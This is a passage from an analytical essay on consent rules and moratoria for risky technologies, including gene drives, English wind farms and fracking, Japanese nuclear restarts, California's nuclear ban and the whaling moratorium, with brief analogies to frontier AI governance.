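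Two motions reached IUCN's congress in Abu Dhabi in October 2025. Motion 87 proposed the new policy, under which decisions on synthetic biology would be made case by case. Members adopted it on 14 October, with 88% in favour according to Revive & Restore. IUCN said the policy neither supports nor opposes the technology.

Under the moratorium proposed in Motion 133, members would not consider releasing GM wild organisms that could reproduce and spread in nature, including gene-drive organisms, until a later congress "formally votes to decide otherwise", according to the text in IUCN's *Moratorium on genetically engineering wild species in natural ecosystems* (2025). Research in containment could continue. An Australian member, Minderoo, tried to have the motion ruled out of order, arguing that it contradicted the Convention's decision 14/19, the compromise that campaigners had welcomed in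 2018. Members approved five amendments on 15 October and then narrowly rejected the amended motion.

The margin was one vote, according to *IUCN votes on gene editing in conservation* (2025) by GMWatch, which backed the moratorium. At IUCN, governments, their agencies and local authorities vote in one chamber, and NGOs and indigenous peoples' organisations in the other. A motion needs a majority in both, according to Comité français de l'UICN's *Congrès mondial de l'Union internationale pour la conservation de la nature* (2025). GMWatch does not give the count for each chamber, so its figure doesn't show that members as a whole were evenly divided, as one chamber may have been comfortably in favour.

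The same voting rule would have protected the moratorium if it had passed. The exit condition was clear because it required only a vote, and nobody would have had to decide what counts as safe. But the congress meets only every four years, and lifting the halt would presumably have needed a majority in both chambers, so either governments or NGOs alone could have kept it in place. A single vote in 2025 decided which side would need majorities in both chambers to change the outcome at the next congress.

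Supporters of the moratorium argued mainly that nobody can take back a living thing once it breeds in the wild. Opponents answered that a blanket halt would rule out tools that might save species from disease or invasive predators. Each side had an open letter signed by more than a hundred scientists. Indigenous groups and their allies did not all vote the same way. The federation of Amazonian indigenous organisations co-sponsored the moratorium, and Grist reported that the federation demanded free, prior and informed consent before anyone considers using the technology. But the Forest Peoples Programme, a British organisation that defends the rights of forest communities, voted for the case-by-case policy, according to GMWatch's list.

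### Target Malaria in Burkina Faso

Target Malaria is a non-profit research consortium, led from Imperial College London, that hopes eventually to use gene drives against the mosquitoes that spread malaria in Africa. The Gates Foundation is one of its main funders. The consortium began work in Burkina Faso in 2012 with the country's Institute of Health Sciences Research. It planned to move in stages, starting with GM mosquitoes that could not spread their genetic changes widely.

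In July 2019 the team released several thousand male mosquitoes in the village of Bana. Most were genetically modified to be sterile, and the rest were unmodified males for comparison. Male mosquitoes do not bite, and sterile ones leave no descendants. The scientists wanted to learn how long the mosquitoes lived and how far they flew, and did not expect the release to reduce malaria. They found that the modified males died sooner and flew less far than the unmodified ones. Burkinabè staff and regulators also gained practice with a low-risk release.

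The next release was on 11 August 2025 in another village, Souroukoudingan. Kupferschmidt (2025) reported in *After 'humiliating' raid, Burkina Faso halts 'gene drive' project to fight malaria* that it consisted of about 16,000 male mosquitoes that father almost only sons. These males were fertile, but they had no gene drive, so their genetic alteration passes to only about half of their offspring and should fade away. The national biosafety agency, the environmental assessment agency and a health research ethics committee had all approved the release. The villages at the field sites had also agreed, according to Target Malaria (2025).

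None of this protected the project for long. On 18 August the authorities sealed the buildings holding the mosquitoes. On 22 August the research ministry announced that all of Target Malaria's activities in the country had stopped and that officials would destroy the remaining samples, as APAnews' *Burkina Faso ends flagship malaria project* (2025) reported.

The reason for the halt is unclear, as the ministry's announcement gave none, according to Patinvoh (2025), in *Burkina*. National Daily's *Burkina Faso halts Bill Gates–backed genetically modified Mosquito program* attributed the decision to ethical, ecological and sovereignty concerns, and linked it to the military government's hostility to foreign-backed NGOs. Kupferschmidt described a disinformation campaign before the raid and said that the government had cited a lack of public support. A local coalition that monitors biotechnology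 had also campaigned against the release, and not all of its objections were disinformation. It complained of a lack of transparency and of ecological risks, which are reasonable worries about a programme whose stated aim is a gene drive, even if the insects in Souroukoudingan did not carry one.

Three national bodies had approved the release, so it had official authority, but its acceptance lasted less than a week. The halt did no better on consent, since there is no sign that ministers asked the villages that had agreed to the release. If public support was the reason for the halt, ministers do not appear to have measured it. Kenya's cabinet had imposed its 2012 GM ban in much the same way, but Burkina Faso's government halted a project that had at least tried to consult.

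### Individual consent and community agreement

Target Malaria asks for individual consent from people who take part in its research, such as householders who let staff collect mosquitoes in their bedrooms. They can refuse, or change their minds later. But for a release, it asks the village to agree as a community. Before the 2019 release, staff spent years holding meetings in and around Bana. They worked out ways to explain genetic terms in Dioula, a local language, put on plays, and took villagers to see the laboratory's mosquitoes. The village then agreed through representatives, without a signature from every resident.

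The main argument for this arrangement is practical. People cannot opt out of the mosquitoes in their village the way a patient can leave a drug trial. If every resident had to consent, one household could block a malaria project for all its neighbours, including parents who badly want it. Governments already spray insecticide and treat drinking water without asking each person. But the value of a community's agreement depends on how the community decides. Village leaders may not speak for women, young people or recent arrivals, and people who objected still have to live with the result.

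Critics also object that Target Malaria, which wants the release, itself explains the risks, answers the questions, asks for agreement and reports what the village decided, in a place where a well-funded project may be a welcome source of jobs. In 2018 the ETC Group, which campaigns against gene drives, released a film in which people from the area said they had not been properly consulted. The group picked its interviewees, so the film doesn't show how common that view was. But Target Malaria also has an interest in how the villages' agreement is reported.

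Target Malaria has a conflict of interest even if, as it could argue, regulators expect developers to consult, an ethics committee reviewed its work, and the villages might otherwise have heard from nobody. Cambridge largely avoided this conflict in 1976 because the city, not the universities, chose the residents' panel. To do the same, Burkina Faso would have needed a body with its own money and experts, controlled by neither Target Malaria nor its critics.

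Residents of Souroukoudingan could judge a release of insects whose genetic alteration would fade. Although that release was a step towards gene drives, whose alterations would persist, their agreement to it could not count as consent to a gene drive. Developers who work in stages should ask for consent again at each stage, and be ready to stop if it is refused.

### Who can consent for an ecosystem?

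A sensible rule is that the group making a decision should cover roughly the area the decision affects. Under this rule, a household can decide whether researchers enter its home, and a village can reasonably decide about sterile males that will be dead within weeks, but neither can decide about a gene drive that might spread across West Africa.

A state has a better claim, because it has regulators, courts and at least some responsibility for everyone inside its borders. But Burkina Faso's government took power in a coup, so neither its permission nor its refusal is good evidence of what its citizens want. Even an elected government in Burkina Faso could not consent for Mali or Ghana. The Cartagena Protocol requires a country to notify and consult its neighbours when a release may cross the border and do significant harm, but it does not give them a veto.

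The remaining option is a regional decision. African governments have discussed gene drives together, and an African Union expert panel recommended in 2018 that they support the research. The Economic Community of West African States, the main regional bloc, would be a natural place to make a binding decision, but Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger left it in January 2025. If every country had to agree, a government with little malaria could block a tool that a neighbour needed. If a majority were enough, some countries would receive the drive against their will.

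Frontier AI has the same problem on a larger scale. If systems trained in one country could endanger people everywhere, that country's voters cannot consent for people elsewhere, even if their own procedure is fair.

### What waiting costs

People who die of malaria while others deliberate have not consented to the delay. *Entomological lessons from the first release of genetically modified mosquitoes in Africa*, a post about the 2019 release, reports that Burkina Faso, a country of 21 million people, has over 12 million malaria cases and nearly 30,000 malaria deaths a year. The World Health Organization's more recent estimates of deaths are much lower but still well above 10,000. Most of the dead are small children. Few of the people who voted in Abu Dhabi face a comparable risk.

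The number of deaths a moratorium would cause depends on whether gene drives work. Suppose malaria kills 15,000 people a year in Burkina Faso and a successful gene drive would prevent a third of those deaths. Each year of delay would then result in 5,000 additional deaths there, or an expected 1,000 if the drive had only a one-in-five chance of working. These inputs are guesses. Better vaccines and bed nets would lower the estimate, but a drive that worked across the continent would raise it many times over.

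The August 2025 halt did not directly cause deaths on that scale, because the mosquitoes it stopped were not meant to reduce malaria and no gene drive was ready for release. It probably delayed the research, and the length of the delay depends on how quickly teams in other countries can make up the work.

The argument from malaria deaths is strong against a halt with no clear way to end it, but weaker against a short delay to get a neighbour's agreement or to let someone other than the developer explain the risks. A bad release could harm the people the project hopes to protect, and they could not undo it. The collapse in Burkina Faso also suggests that narrow consent can lead to delays. The project had gathered official approvals and local agreements over thirteen years, but it had too little support in the rest of the country to survive a week of hostility.

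## What happened when going ahead required local consent?

In Burkina Faso, a village agreed to a mosquito release and the national government stopped the project anyway. England and Japan have given local agreement more weight, making it a condition, at least in name, for wind farms and fracking in England and for restarting nuclear reactors in Japan. These are the closest tests so far of a rule that a halt continues until the public agrees. England's rule almost ended the building of onshore wind farms, although most people there like them. Its promise to require local consent for fracking collapsed in about five weeks, before ministers had worked out what consent meant. By January 2026 Japan had restarted fifteen reactors, the latest in a prefecture where most residents thought the conditions for a restart had not been met.

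### England's test for onshore wind

The Conservatives won the general election of May 2015 after promising to give local people the final say on wind farms. On 18 June ministers announced two tests for any new turbine (Hansard, *Written Statements*, 2015). The site had to be in an area that a local or neighbourhood plan identified as suitable for wind energy. After consultation, the council also had to find that the planning impacts identified by local communities had been "fully addressed and therefore the proposal has their backing". Ministers left each council to judge how many people had to back a proposal and how near they had to live.

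The word "fully" made the second test very hard to pass. A developer can move a turbine away from a bat roost or limit its noise at night, but can't hide a structure a hundred metres tall. If one resident named the view as an impact and stayed unhappy, a cautious council could decide that the developer had not fully addressed it. Windemer (2023), a planning researcher at the University of the West of England, points out that ministers dropped the word "therefore" when they moved the test into national planning policy. Dealing with the impacts had previously counted as showing local backing, but now the council had to be satisfied on both points separately. In September 2023 ministers admitted that councils had sometimes taken a single person's objection as a lack of community backing (Parallel Parliament, 2023).

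Windemer's figures for new wind farms in England, from a government planning database, show how far activity fell:

| | 2009–2014 | 2016–2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Sites developers applied for | 282 | 14 |
| Turbines they applied for | 1,232 | 20 |
| Wind farms approved | 159 | 12 |
| Turbines approved | 737 | 21 |
| Capacity approved | 1,624 MW | 48 MW |

Councils and planning inspectors approved nearly as many wind farms in the second period as developers applied for, partly because some of the applications dated from before the new rule. So little of the fall came from refusals; developers had mostly stopped applying.

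In most of the country, developers had no reason to apply because they could not pass the first test, which required a site to be in an area identified as suitable for wind. Windemer found that 90% of councils had identified no such area, and that none of the 2,990 neighbourhood plans she checked met the requirement. Many of these councils had not decided against wind power. Some lacked the staff to do the mapping, and one council told her that councils feared a dispute over turbines would derail the rest of their plans, including those for housing. Others left the job to neighbourhood groups, which mostly weren't interested. Cheltenham's plan identified no areas because wind proposals were unlikely, which made such proposals even less likely.

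Local support did not solve this problem. When a community energy company proposed a turbine in Bristol, planning officers reported in 2020 that it had a lot of public support, but warned that approval might be open to legal challenge because the city had not identified any suitable areas for turbines. Bristol approved it anyway, but other councils might well not have taken that risk.

The planning rule was only one cause of the fall. On the day ministers announced it, they also said they would close the main subsidy scheme to new onshore wind a year early. Comparing England with Scotland roughly separates the two causes, because Scottish developers also lost the subsidy but did not face England's planning tests. Farmers Weekly's *Why England's onshore wind planning rules need reform* reported that England had given permission for only 15 new turbines in five years, while Scotland had brought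 46 into operation in six months. Scotland is windier and emptier, so the comparison exaggerates the effect of the rule. But after subsidies returned in 2021, English applications did not recover until the rule had gone, which suggests that the rule mattered a great deal.

National polls showed majority support for onshore wind throughout. About two-thirds of people supported it in the government's 2015 survey, and 78% did in the polling cited by Windemer (2024), in *Regen welcomes the removal of the planning restrictions on onshore wind*. Most of these people would never live beside a turbine, so the polls don't show whether the neighbours agreed. But the planning rule didn't measure the neighbours' views either, because it required no ballot or survey, and a planning consultation attracts the same kind of self-selected critics as the open meetings on GM crops did.

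In 2023 the Conservatives changed the requirement that local concerns about turbines be "fully" addressed to "appropriately" addressed, and told councils to consider the views of the whole community. This had little effect, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2024), which notes that developers built only one turbine in England that year. Labour removed both tests on 8 July 2024, four days after winning the general election. The UK government's *Policy statement on onshore wind* (2024) called them a "de facto ban" and said that councils had often treated any opposition as enough to refuse a turbine. Full Fact's *What does the Chancellor mean when she talks about ending 'ban'* (2024) explained that no law had ever formally banned turbines.

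In 2025 developers applied to build 233 MW of onshore wind in England, more than in the previous nine years combined, according to Energy Global's *UK onshore wind project pipeline reaches 50 GW milestone*. That was less than 5% of the UK total, so the recovery is in its early stages.

Both the rule and its removal do well on the consent test of authority, since each followed an election in which the winning party had made its position on wind farms clear. The removal does less well on hearing those affected, because it took effect the day ministers announced it. Wind farms in England no longer need neighbours' consent. Residents can still object, but the council now weighs their objections against the wind farm's benefits, and the government plans to make developers compensate them. Under a bill now in Parliament, developers would have to offer communities a stake of up to 20% in new renewable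 projects and make regular payments of at least £250,000 a year for a 50 MW wind farm, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Energy Secretary to protect Britain from "broken" energy system* (2026).

### Fracking and the consent nobody defined

Companies frack for shale gas by pumping fluid underground at high pressure to crack the rock. Cuadrilla is the only company to have done this in England. In 2015 Lancashire's county council refused permission for its site at Preston New Road, near Blackpool, but a minister overruled the council the following year. In August 2019 the site produced a magnitude 2.9 tremor, and Cuadrilla had to suspend work (S&P Global, 2022). That November the government stopped fracking across England until there was compelling new evidence about its safety. Like California's nuclear law, the moratorium therefore set a scientific condition for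 lifting it.

Liz Truss became prime minister in September 2022, when Russia's invasion of Ukraine had made gas scarce and expensive. She had promised to allow fracking where local people supported it, and her government lifted the moratorium on 22 September. City AM's *Backing fracking* noted that the British Geological Survey's review of the science came out the same day. The review found that forecasting tremors was still very difficult. According to the onshore drilling news site Drill or Drop (2022), the campaign group Frack Free United had already complained that lifting the moratorium required new evidence and there wasn't any.

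The business secretary, Jacob Rees-Mogg, argued that companies needed to drill more wells to produce the evidence. He had a point, since Cuadrilla had fracked only three shale wells and the moratorium prevented any more fracking. It is hard to meet a condition that requires evidence if the halt forbids the work that would produce it. But the government had promised to wait for evidence, and it was now offering local consent instead.

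Ministers could not explain what local consent meant. Mark Menzies, the Conservative MP whose constituency included Preston New Road, asked how his constituents would give and demonstrate it. Rees-Mogg answered that companies would have to come up with "packages" that made their plans welcome, according to the *Parliamentary Debate* of 22 September. An MP in a later *Parliamentary Debate* quoted him as calling compensation and consent "two sides of the same coin". ACE's *Government lifts ban on fracking amidst widespread opposition* reported that he would not commit to letting communities block a project. He also said it was in the national interest for people near the sites to "tolerate a higher degree of risk and disturbance". Another MP pointed out that only 17% of the public supported fracking, according to Drill or Drop's *Tory anger at lifting fracking moratorium* (2022).

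Payment can be part of fair consent. People who put up with lorries and tremors so that everyone else can have gas deserve compensation, and some might happily accept a good offer. But they consent only if they could have refused, and Rees-Mogg did not say how a community could refuse or who would speak for it.

On 19 October Labour forced a vote in Parliament on banning fracking. To keep its own MPs' support, the government promised to consult on a system of local consent. It won the vote, amid confusion over whether Conservative MPs were free to rebel, and Truss resigned the next day. Her successor, Rishi Sunak, restored the moratorium within days of taking office. No company had fracked a well while it was lifted. Ministers had the legal power to lift the moratorium, but their party had won the 2019 election on a promise not to support fracking unless the science showed it was safe. The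 decision also does badly on the other four consent tests.

The Energy Independence Bill, which the Labour government introduced on 4 November 2026, aims to block fracking permanently, according to Holder (2026), in *Energy Independence Bill*. But Hayhurst (2026), in *Government refuses to block lower-volume fracking*, explains that the moratorium applies only to operations that inject more than 1,000 cubic metres of fluid in one stage or 10,000 in total. Companies want to use smaller volumes at three sites in Yorkshire and Lincolnshire. The energy minister Martin McCluskey told MPs that there was no clear evidence of such work causing tremors that people could feel. Alison Hume, whose constituency includes one of the sites, replied that it brought the same risks, noise, flares and lorries. McCluskey may be right about the tremors, but lorry traffic doesn't depend much on the volume of fluid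 injected.

### Japan's two approvals

Japan shut all its reactors after the Fukushima disaster of March 2011. To restart one, a power company must by law first get approval from the Nuclear Regulation Authority, created in 2012 to apply stricter safety standards. By custom, though no law requires it, the company and the national government then seek the agreement of the town or village that hosts the plant and of its prefecture, the regional level of government. The custom rests partly on safety agreements between power companies and local governments, and partly on the reluctance of national politicians to override a governor. It covers questions the regulator does not assess, above all whether the evacuation plans, which local governments write, would get people out in an accident.

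The Kashiwazaki-Kariwa nuclear plant in Niigata prefecture is the world's largest, and is owned by TEPCO, which also ran the Fukushima plant. The regulator cleared two of its seven reactors, units 6 and 7, in December 2017, according to World Nuclear News' *Tepco restarts Kashiwazaki-Kariwa reactor*. Niigata's governors would not agree to a restart until the prefecture had finished its own reviews of the Fukushima accident, its effects on people's lives, and evacuation. In 2021 the regulator also barred TEPCO from operating the plant because of serious security failures, and it did not lift the order until the end of 2023.

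The governor, Hideyo Hanazumi, had promised to let the people of Niigata judge his decision, but had not said how. Campaigners collected about 143,000 signatures for a referendum, but the prefectural assembly voted it down in April 2025. DW reported that in a survey published that October, 60% of residents said the conditions for a restart had not been met and nearly 70% were worried about TEPCO running the plant. Hanazumi approved the restart in November. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Japan clears Kashiwazaki Kariwa 6 restart*, he conceded that opinion still seemed divided, but expected understanding to spread as residents received accurate information. The recruits in *GM Nation?*, however, had grown more opposed as they learned more.

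Hanazumi then asked the assembly for a vote of confidence and said he would resign if he lost. He won on 22 December. Argus Media's *Japan's Niigata assembly backs Tepco's nuclear return* (2025) reported that the motion was attached to a small budget for activities related to the restart. These included public relations, according to Jiji Press' *Niigata Assembly OKs Restart of TEPCO N-Power Plant* (2025). Members who liked the governor but opposed the restart could not vote on the two separately.

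TEPCO started unit 6 on 21 January 2026, as Nuclear News' *TEPCO restarts Kashiwazaki Kariwa Unit 6* (2026) reported. It stopped the reactor the next day after an alarm and started it again in February. The Star's *Clear path for nuclear comeback* (2025) counted 14 earlier restarts among Japan's 33 operable reactors, so unit 6 was the fifteenth. TEPCO plans to restart unit 7 by 2030.

Niigata's decision passes the first consent test and does fairly well on the second and third, because residents had years of reviews and hearings. The fourth is harder to judge. Niigata had been able to refuse, since it withheld agreement for years. But by late 2025 the national government was pressing the governor to agree, and the assembly had ruled out the only procedure that would have let residents themselves say no.

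### Payments, neighbours and courts

Since the 1970s the Japanese state has paid subsidies to areas that host power plants, and many host towns have come to depend on them. At Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, TEPCO promised Niigata about ¥100 billion (roughly $640 million) over a decade, as well as new investment in local industry, according to Nuclear News' *Japan set to restart Kashiwazaki-Kariwa*. World Nuclear News reported that TEPCO would gain about ¥100 billion a year from running both reactors, so the company is offering roughly a tenth of its gain over the decade. The terms discussed alongside the restart also included new evacuation roads, close monitoring of TEPCO and a review of how the state allocates its subsidies.

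Supporters see this as a fair return for accepting a risk on behalf of the cities that use the electricity, while critics see a poor region under pressure to agree. The evacuation roads are the easiest part to defend because they reduce the danger to residents, whereas cash only compensates them for it.

A bigger weakness is that some towns at risk from an accident can't block a restart. After Fukushima, the government told local authorities within about 30 kilometres of a plant to prepare evacuation plans. Around 420,000 people live that close to Kashiwazaki-Kariwa. But by custom, only the host municipalities and the prefecture have to agree to a restart.

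Some of those left out have gone to court, as opponents did in Kenya. In March 2016 residents of Shiga prefecture won an order stopping two reactors at Takahama, in neighbouring Fukui, one of which was already running. A higher court cancelled the order a year later. In 2021 another court blocked the restart of the Tokai No. 2 plant, north-east of Tokyo, because more than 900,000 people lived within 30 kilometres and most of their local authorities had no adequate evacuation plan. These injunctions gave outsiders some protection, but it came late in the process and depended heavily on which judges heard the case.

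### Five choices in a consent rule

Anyone who makes consent a condition has to answer at least five questions, and the English and Japanese rules answered them very differently.

| | English wind farms, 2015–2024 | English fracking, 2022 | Japanese reactors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who counts? | "Affected" communities, undefined | Undefined | Host municipality and prefecture |
| How much support is enough? | Undefined, but sometimes no objections at all | Undefined | Agreement of elected leaders, often with an assembly vote |
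| Who certifies it? | The council, or an inspector or minister on appeal | Nobody appointed | The mayor and the governor |
| Does silence mean yes? | No | Undefined | No |
| Can people withdraw consent? | Not easily once a turbine has permission | Undefined | Not by law |

The threshold matters more as the group gets larger. Suppose 300 households live near a proposed turbine, and each has a 1% chance of objecting whatever the developer does. If they decide independently, the chance that none of them objects is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. For 1,000 households, it is about 1 in 23,000. A rule that lets one objection block a project is therefore close to a ban in any large community, even one where 99% of people are content. It would be a ban on any technology that affects everyone, such as frontier AI.

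Widening the group whose consent is required has a similar effect if each new member gets a veto. In 2018 the owner of Tokai No. 2 agreed to seek the consent of five nearby cities as well as the host village. This was fairer to people an accident could affect, but it meant the owner had to satisfy six local governments instead of one. The reactor was still shut when Kashiwazaki-Kariwa restarted, although the court ruling and construction problems had also delayed it.

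An English council could block every wind turbine in its area by doing nothing, without having to defend a decision. This rule gets less attention than the objectors but probably did more than any of them to stop wind farms. Governors in Niigata could also wait, and almost eight years passed between the regulator's clearance and the governor's approval, though TEPCO's security failures account for more than two of them. A deadline would help. If a council had a year to identify suitable areas or explain why it had none, opponents could still win, but the council would have to justify its refusal. The Swiss nuclear halt of 1990 went further by ending after ten years unless voters renewed it.

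The weakest point in Japan's system is that residents have little power to withdraw consent once a plant has restarted. In 2016 voters in Kagoshima prefecture elected a governor who had promised to seek a shutdown of the Sendai plant, which had restarted the year before with his predecessor's agreement. He asked the power company to stop its reactors, and it refused. A company would find it hard to restart a plant without the governor's agreement, but it can largely ignore a governor who objects later. Investors prefer this arrangement because few would pay for a plant that each new governor could close.

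### Protection for neighbours or a minority veto?

Defenders of local consent argue that the people who live with a project should not have to accept it just because more people elsewhere will benefit. The case is strongest for nuclear power. The Fukushima accident drove more than 100,000 people from their homes, although most of the plant's electricity had gone to the Tokyo area. Niigata's power to refuse also gave it leverage, and TEPCO probably would not have offered as much without it.

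Critics object that local consent lets a few people block what most of the country wants, and that those who lose from a refusal, such as people paying higher electricity bills, have no say. English wind farms are a good example. Turbines spoil views and make some noise, but they can be removed, and many people share the benefits. A veto is hard to justify for harm of that size, and the English rule even hindered communities that wanted a turbine.

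Neither rule measured what most local residents wanted. In England, councils and developers gave too much weight to the possibility of an objection. In Niigata, elected politicians approved a restart that the October survey suggested residents were not ready for. Hanazumi's supporters can reply that voters elect governors and assemblies to make such decisions, and that telling a survey the conditions for a restart have not been met is different from voting against it. Still, if the people living nearby had decided by simple majority ballot, England would probably have approved more wind farms, and Kashiwazaki-Kariwa might have stayed shut.

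## Were conditions of scientific proof or broad social agreement ever met?

Ministers who stopped fracking in England in 2019 said it could resume only with compelling new evidence, but a later government lifted the halt without any. California has barred new nuclear plants since 1976, pending federal approval of a way to dispose of their waste. Governments suspended commercial whaling while scientists worked out safe catches, and kept the suspension after that work was finished. In 2015 the organisers of a scientific summit said nobody should edit genes that children will inherit without "broad societal consensus", and there is still no agreed way to tell when that has been reached. Britain lifted its ban on mitochondrial donation, a related treatment, but its law had required a vote in Parliament, not proof or consensus.

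### California waits for Washington

In June 1976 Californians voted by about two to one against an initiative that could have stopped new nuclear reactors and closed the state's existing ones. The legislature had passed milder laws a few days earlier, partly to head off the initiative. The most important of these laws bars the state's Energy Commission from licensing a new nuclear plant until it finds that there is a demonstrated way to dispose of high-level waste, and that the responsible federal agency has approved that method. The commission must also report its finding to the legislature, according to LegalFix's *Section 25524.2*. High-level waste is mainly spent reactor fuel, which stays dangerous for hundreds of thousands of years.

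This is a better exit condition than most. The legislators specified what must be true and who must certify it, which India's environment minister did not do for Bt brinjal. But neither the commission nor the federal nuclear regulator has ever made the finding, according to an analysis by the California Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications, *AB 2647* (2026). The federal government was supposed to start taking spent fuel from power plants by 1998. Congress chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada for a permanent store, but the project stalled amid technical problems, lawsuits and rising costs. California's legislature had made its policy depend on a decision by the federal government, which loses little in California by failing to make it. Finland has built a deep repository for spent fuel, but that can't satisfy California's law without American approval.

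The utility PG&E challenged the moratorium, and the US Supreme Court upheld it in 1983 on economic grounds. Only the federal government may regulate nuclear safety, but a state may refuse a plant because of its cost. Without a permanent disposal site, nobody could predict the final cost of a new plant. Opponents of nuclear power still use the cost argument.

In February 2026 two state legislators, a Democrat and a Republican, introduced a bill that would have let California approve reactor designs licensed by the federal government since 2005, according to Bloomberg Government's *California Reconsiders Nuclear Amid AI Power Supply Crunch* (2026). By May their colleagues had amended it to call for a study instead, according to ExchangeMonitor's *California lawmakers backtrack on removing state nuclear ban* (2026). Governor Gavin Newsom signed that version, which leaves the ban unchanged, on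 30 September. The Energy Commission must now report by 1 January 2028 on whether new plants could meet the state's needs at reasonable cost (CalMatters, *AB 2647* (2026)).

There was a real need for a study. Lisa Calderon, the bill's sponsor, said state agencies had left new nuclear plants out of their models of how California could reach 100% clean electricity by 2045 because of the moratorium. The moratorium had discouraged officials from gathering information about whether to keep it. The new law explicitly allows them to study the question.

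Nobody involved suggests that the waste problem is close to a solution. Penn (2026) reports in *Why California Is Reconsidering Its Decision to Shun Nuclear Power* that lawmakers have become much less worried about storing spent fuel and more worried about missing their clean energy goals. So if California lifts the moratorium, it will probably do so by dropping or narrowing the condition. In the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs legislation to accelerate California's fusion industry* (2026), Calderon calls the 1976 law a choice "based on the technologies and needs of that era". The Committee to Bridge the Gap, a campaign group, answers that after fifty years the country is no closer to a responsible solution (Sierra Daily News, *Committee to Bridge the Gap Supports California Nuclear Moratorium*). The campaigners are right that the original reason for the halt still applies,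 but an elected legislature can reasonably decide that it now matters less than something else, and has the authority to do so.

The result might be much like Switzerland's after 2000. Ralph Cavanagh, an environmentalist who helped negotiate an earlier agreement to close California's last nuclear plant, said that no power company in the state had shown "the slightest interest" in building more, because of the cost (Insurance Journal, *California Is Reconsidering Nuclear Energy After 50-Year Ban*, 2026).

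### Scientists find a safe catch, and the whaling halt stays

Commercial hunting had brought several whale species close to extinction by 1972, when a UN conference called for a ten-year halt. The International Whaling Commission (IWC), through which governments regulate whaling, agreed to a moratorium in July 1982. Changing the IWC's binding rules requires three-quarters of the votes cast for or against. The moratorium passed by 25 to 7, or 78%, with 5 abstentions, according to the record of a hearing in the U.S. Congress (1982).

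The new rule set all commercial catch limits at zero from the 1985–86 season. The International Whaling Commission's *Amendments to the Schedule of the International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling* also committed the Commission to keep the zero limits under review "based upon the best scientific advice". By 1990 at the latest, it would assess their effect on whale stocks and consider other limits.

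The International Whaling Commission's *The 'moratorium'* gives two reasons why governments halted commercial whaling. Scientists knew too little about whale numbers for members to agree on catches. Members also disagreed about whether whaling was acceptable at all, which, unlike the uncertainty about numbers, research could not settle.

The IWC's Scientific Committee spent more than eight years developing the Revised Management Procedure, a formula that calculates a catch limit from surveys of a whale population and records of past catches. The less certain the numbers, the lower the limit. The procedure allows no catch from a population below 54% of its size before hunting began, and it sets quotas low enough for populations to climb above 70% of that size, as The Independent's *Head of whaling body quits over 'political move'* explained. The committee's members, about a hundred in all,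 backed the procedure unanimously.

In May 1993 the IWC declined to adopt the formula. The committee's chairman, the British biologist Philip Hammond, resigned, saying the reasons "were nothing to do with science, they were political". He stressed that adopting it would not have committed anyone to ending the moratorium, since governments still had to discuss inspection and whether whalers could kill humanely. *Politics and science in the whaling debate*, a letter to The Independent, asked whether he expected a minority of whaling nations to dominate the commission. It added that nobody outside the committee had established that the catches would be sustainable.

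A year later the International Whaling Commission accepted the formula. Its *Resolution on the Revised Management Scheme* (1994) accepted that the formula completed the main scientific work, but delayed its use until members had also agreed on inspectors and on ways to keep total catches within the limits. This was a fair demand, because a careful quota does little to protect whales if whalers lie about their catches, and governments had just learned that the Soviet Union had under-reported its catches on a large scale, including of blue and humpback whales.

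Members then argued for twelve years about observers on ships, DNA registers for whale meat and who would pay. But inspection does not seem to have been the real obstacle. When the IWC's chairman proposed a complete package in 2004, with whaling confined to national waters for the first few years, one objection was to any link between adopting the scheme and lifting the moratorium. In 2005 Japan proposed a scheme that would have lifted the moratorium. It lost by 23 votes to 29, and needed 39 to pass. By 2006 the talks had reached an impasse.

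The majority later stated its view more openly. In September 2018 members adopted the Florianópolis Declaration by 40 votes to 27, with 4 abstentions (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Highlights and images for 13 September 2018*, 2018). It reaffirms the moratorium and gives the IWC the task of restoring whales to their pre-industrial numbers (International Whaling Commission, *Resolution 2018-5*, 2018). That goal is very different from keeping catches safe, because even a careful regular hunt keeps a population somewhat below the size it would reach without hunting. A commission that took the new goal literally could hardly ever allow one. Britain said it wanted an IWC "without the need for commercial or scientific whaling" (Defra, *Japan's decision to leave the IWC*, 2018), a position that no survey of minke whales could change.

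This supports the judgment of Lieberman and colleagues that the whaling halt was a moral condemnation. People are entitled to think killing whales for profit is cruel or wrong, and to vote accordingly. But it was a mistake to leave a promise about science in the rules as though it were the condition for ending the halt, because the whaling countries could then say, with some justification, that they had waited for the science and the others had changed the condition.

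Japan made this complaint when it announced in December 2018 that it would leave the IWC. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan (2018) cited the unmet 1990 obligation and evidence that some whale stocks were abundant. Since July 2019 Japan has hunted whales commercially in its own waters. It said it would calculate its quotas by the IWC's method, which the IWC itself had never put into effect. Japan also stopped whaling in the Antarctic, where it had been taking whales under a scientific exemption. Norway had never accepted the moratorium, and Iceland rejoined the IWC in 2002 with an objection to it, as Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *67th Meeting of the International Whaling Commission (IWC67)* (2018) explains.

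The latest attempt to reopen the question came at the IWC's meeting in Hobart, Tasmania, in the autumn of 2026, where Antigua and Barbuda proposed a resolution on the "sustainable use" of whales that included a path back to commercial hunting. Grenada withdrew it on the last day without a vote (Kessler 2026, *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling*). Lifting the moratorium requires the same three-quarters majority that made it hard to impose in 1982, so slightly more than a quarter of the votes can keep it in place, whatever the scientists report.

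### "Broad societal consensus" on heritable gene editing

Changes to an embryo's genes, unlike changes to the genes in a patient's blood cells, can pass to all of that person's descendants. In December 2015, months after Chinese researchers reported the first attempts to edit human embryos, the science academies of the United States, Britain and China held an international summit in Washington. The organisers concluded that it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until researchers had resolved the questions of safety and effectiveness and there was "broad societal consensus about the appropriateness of the proposed application".

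The summit's organisers asked for regular reviews, but they didn't say which society had to agree, how broad the agreement had to be or who would announce it. The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence has a very similar pair of conditions.

The second condition soon began to weaken. In 2017 a committee of the US National Academies said that clinical trials might be acceptable one day, for serious diseases and under strict rules. It wanted the public to take part throughout but did not require consensus first. Critics accused the committee of quietly dropping a promise. One defence of the committee is that Americans have never reached consensus on abortion or embryo research, and that regulators can organise public participation but can't produce agreement.

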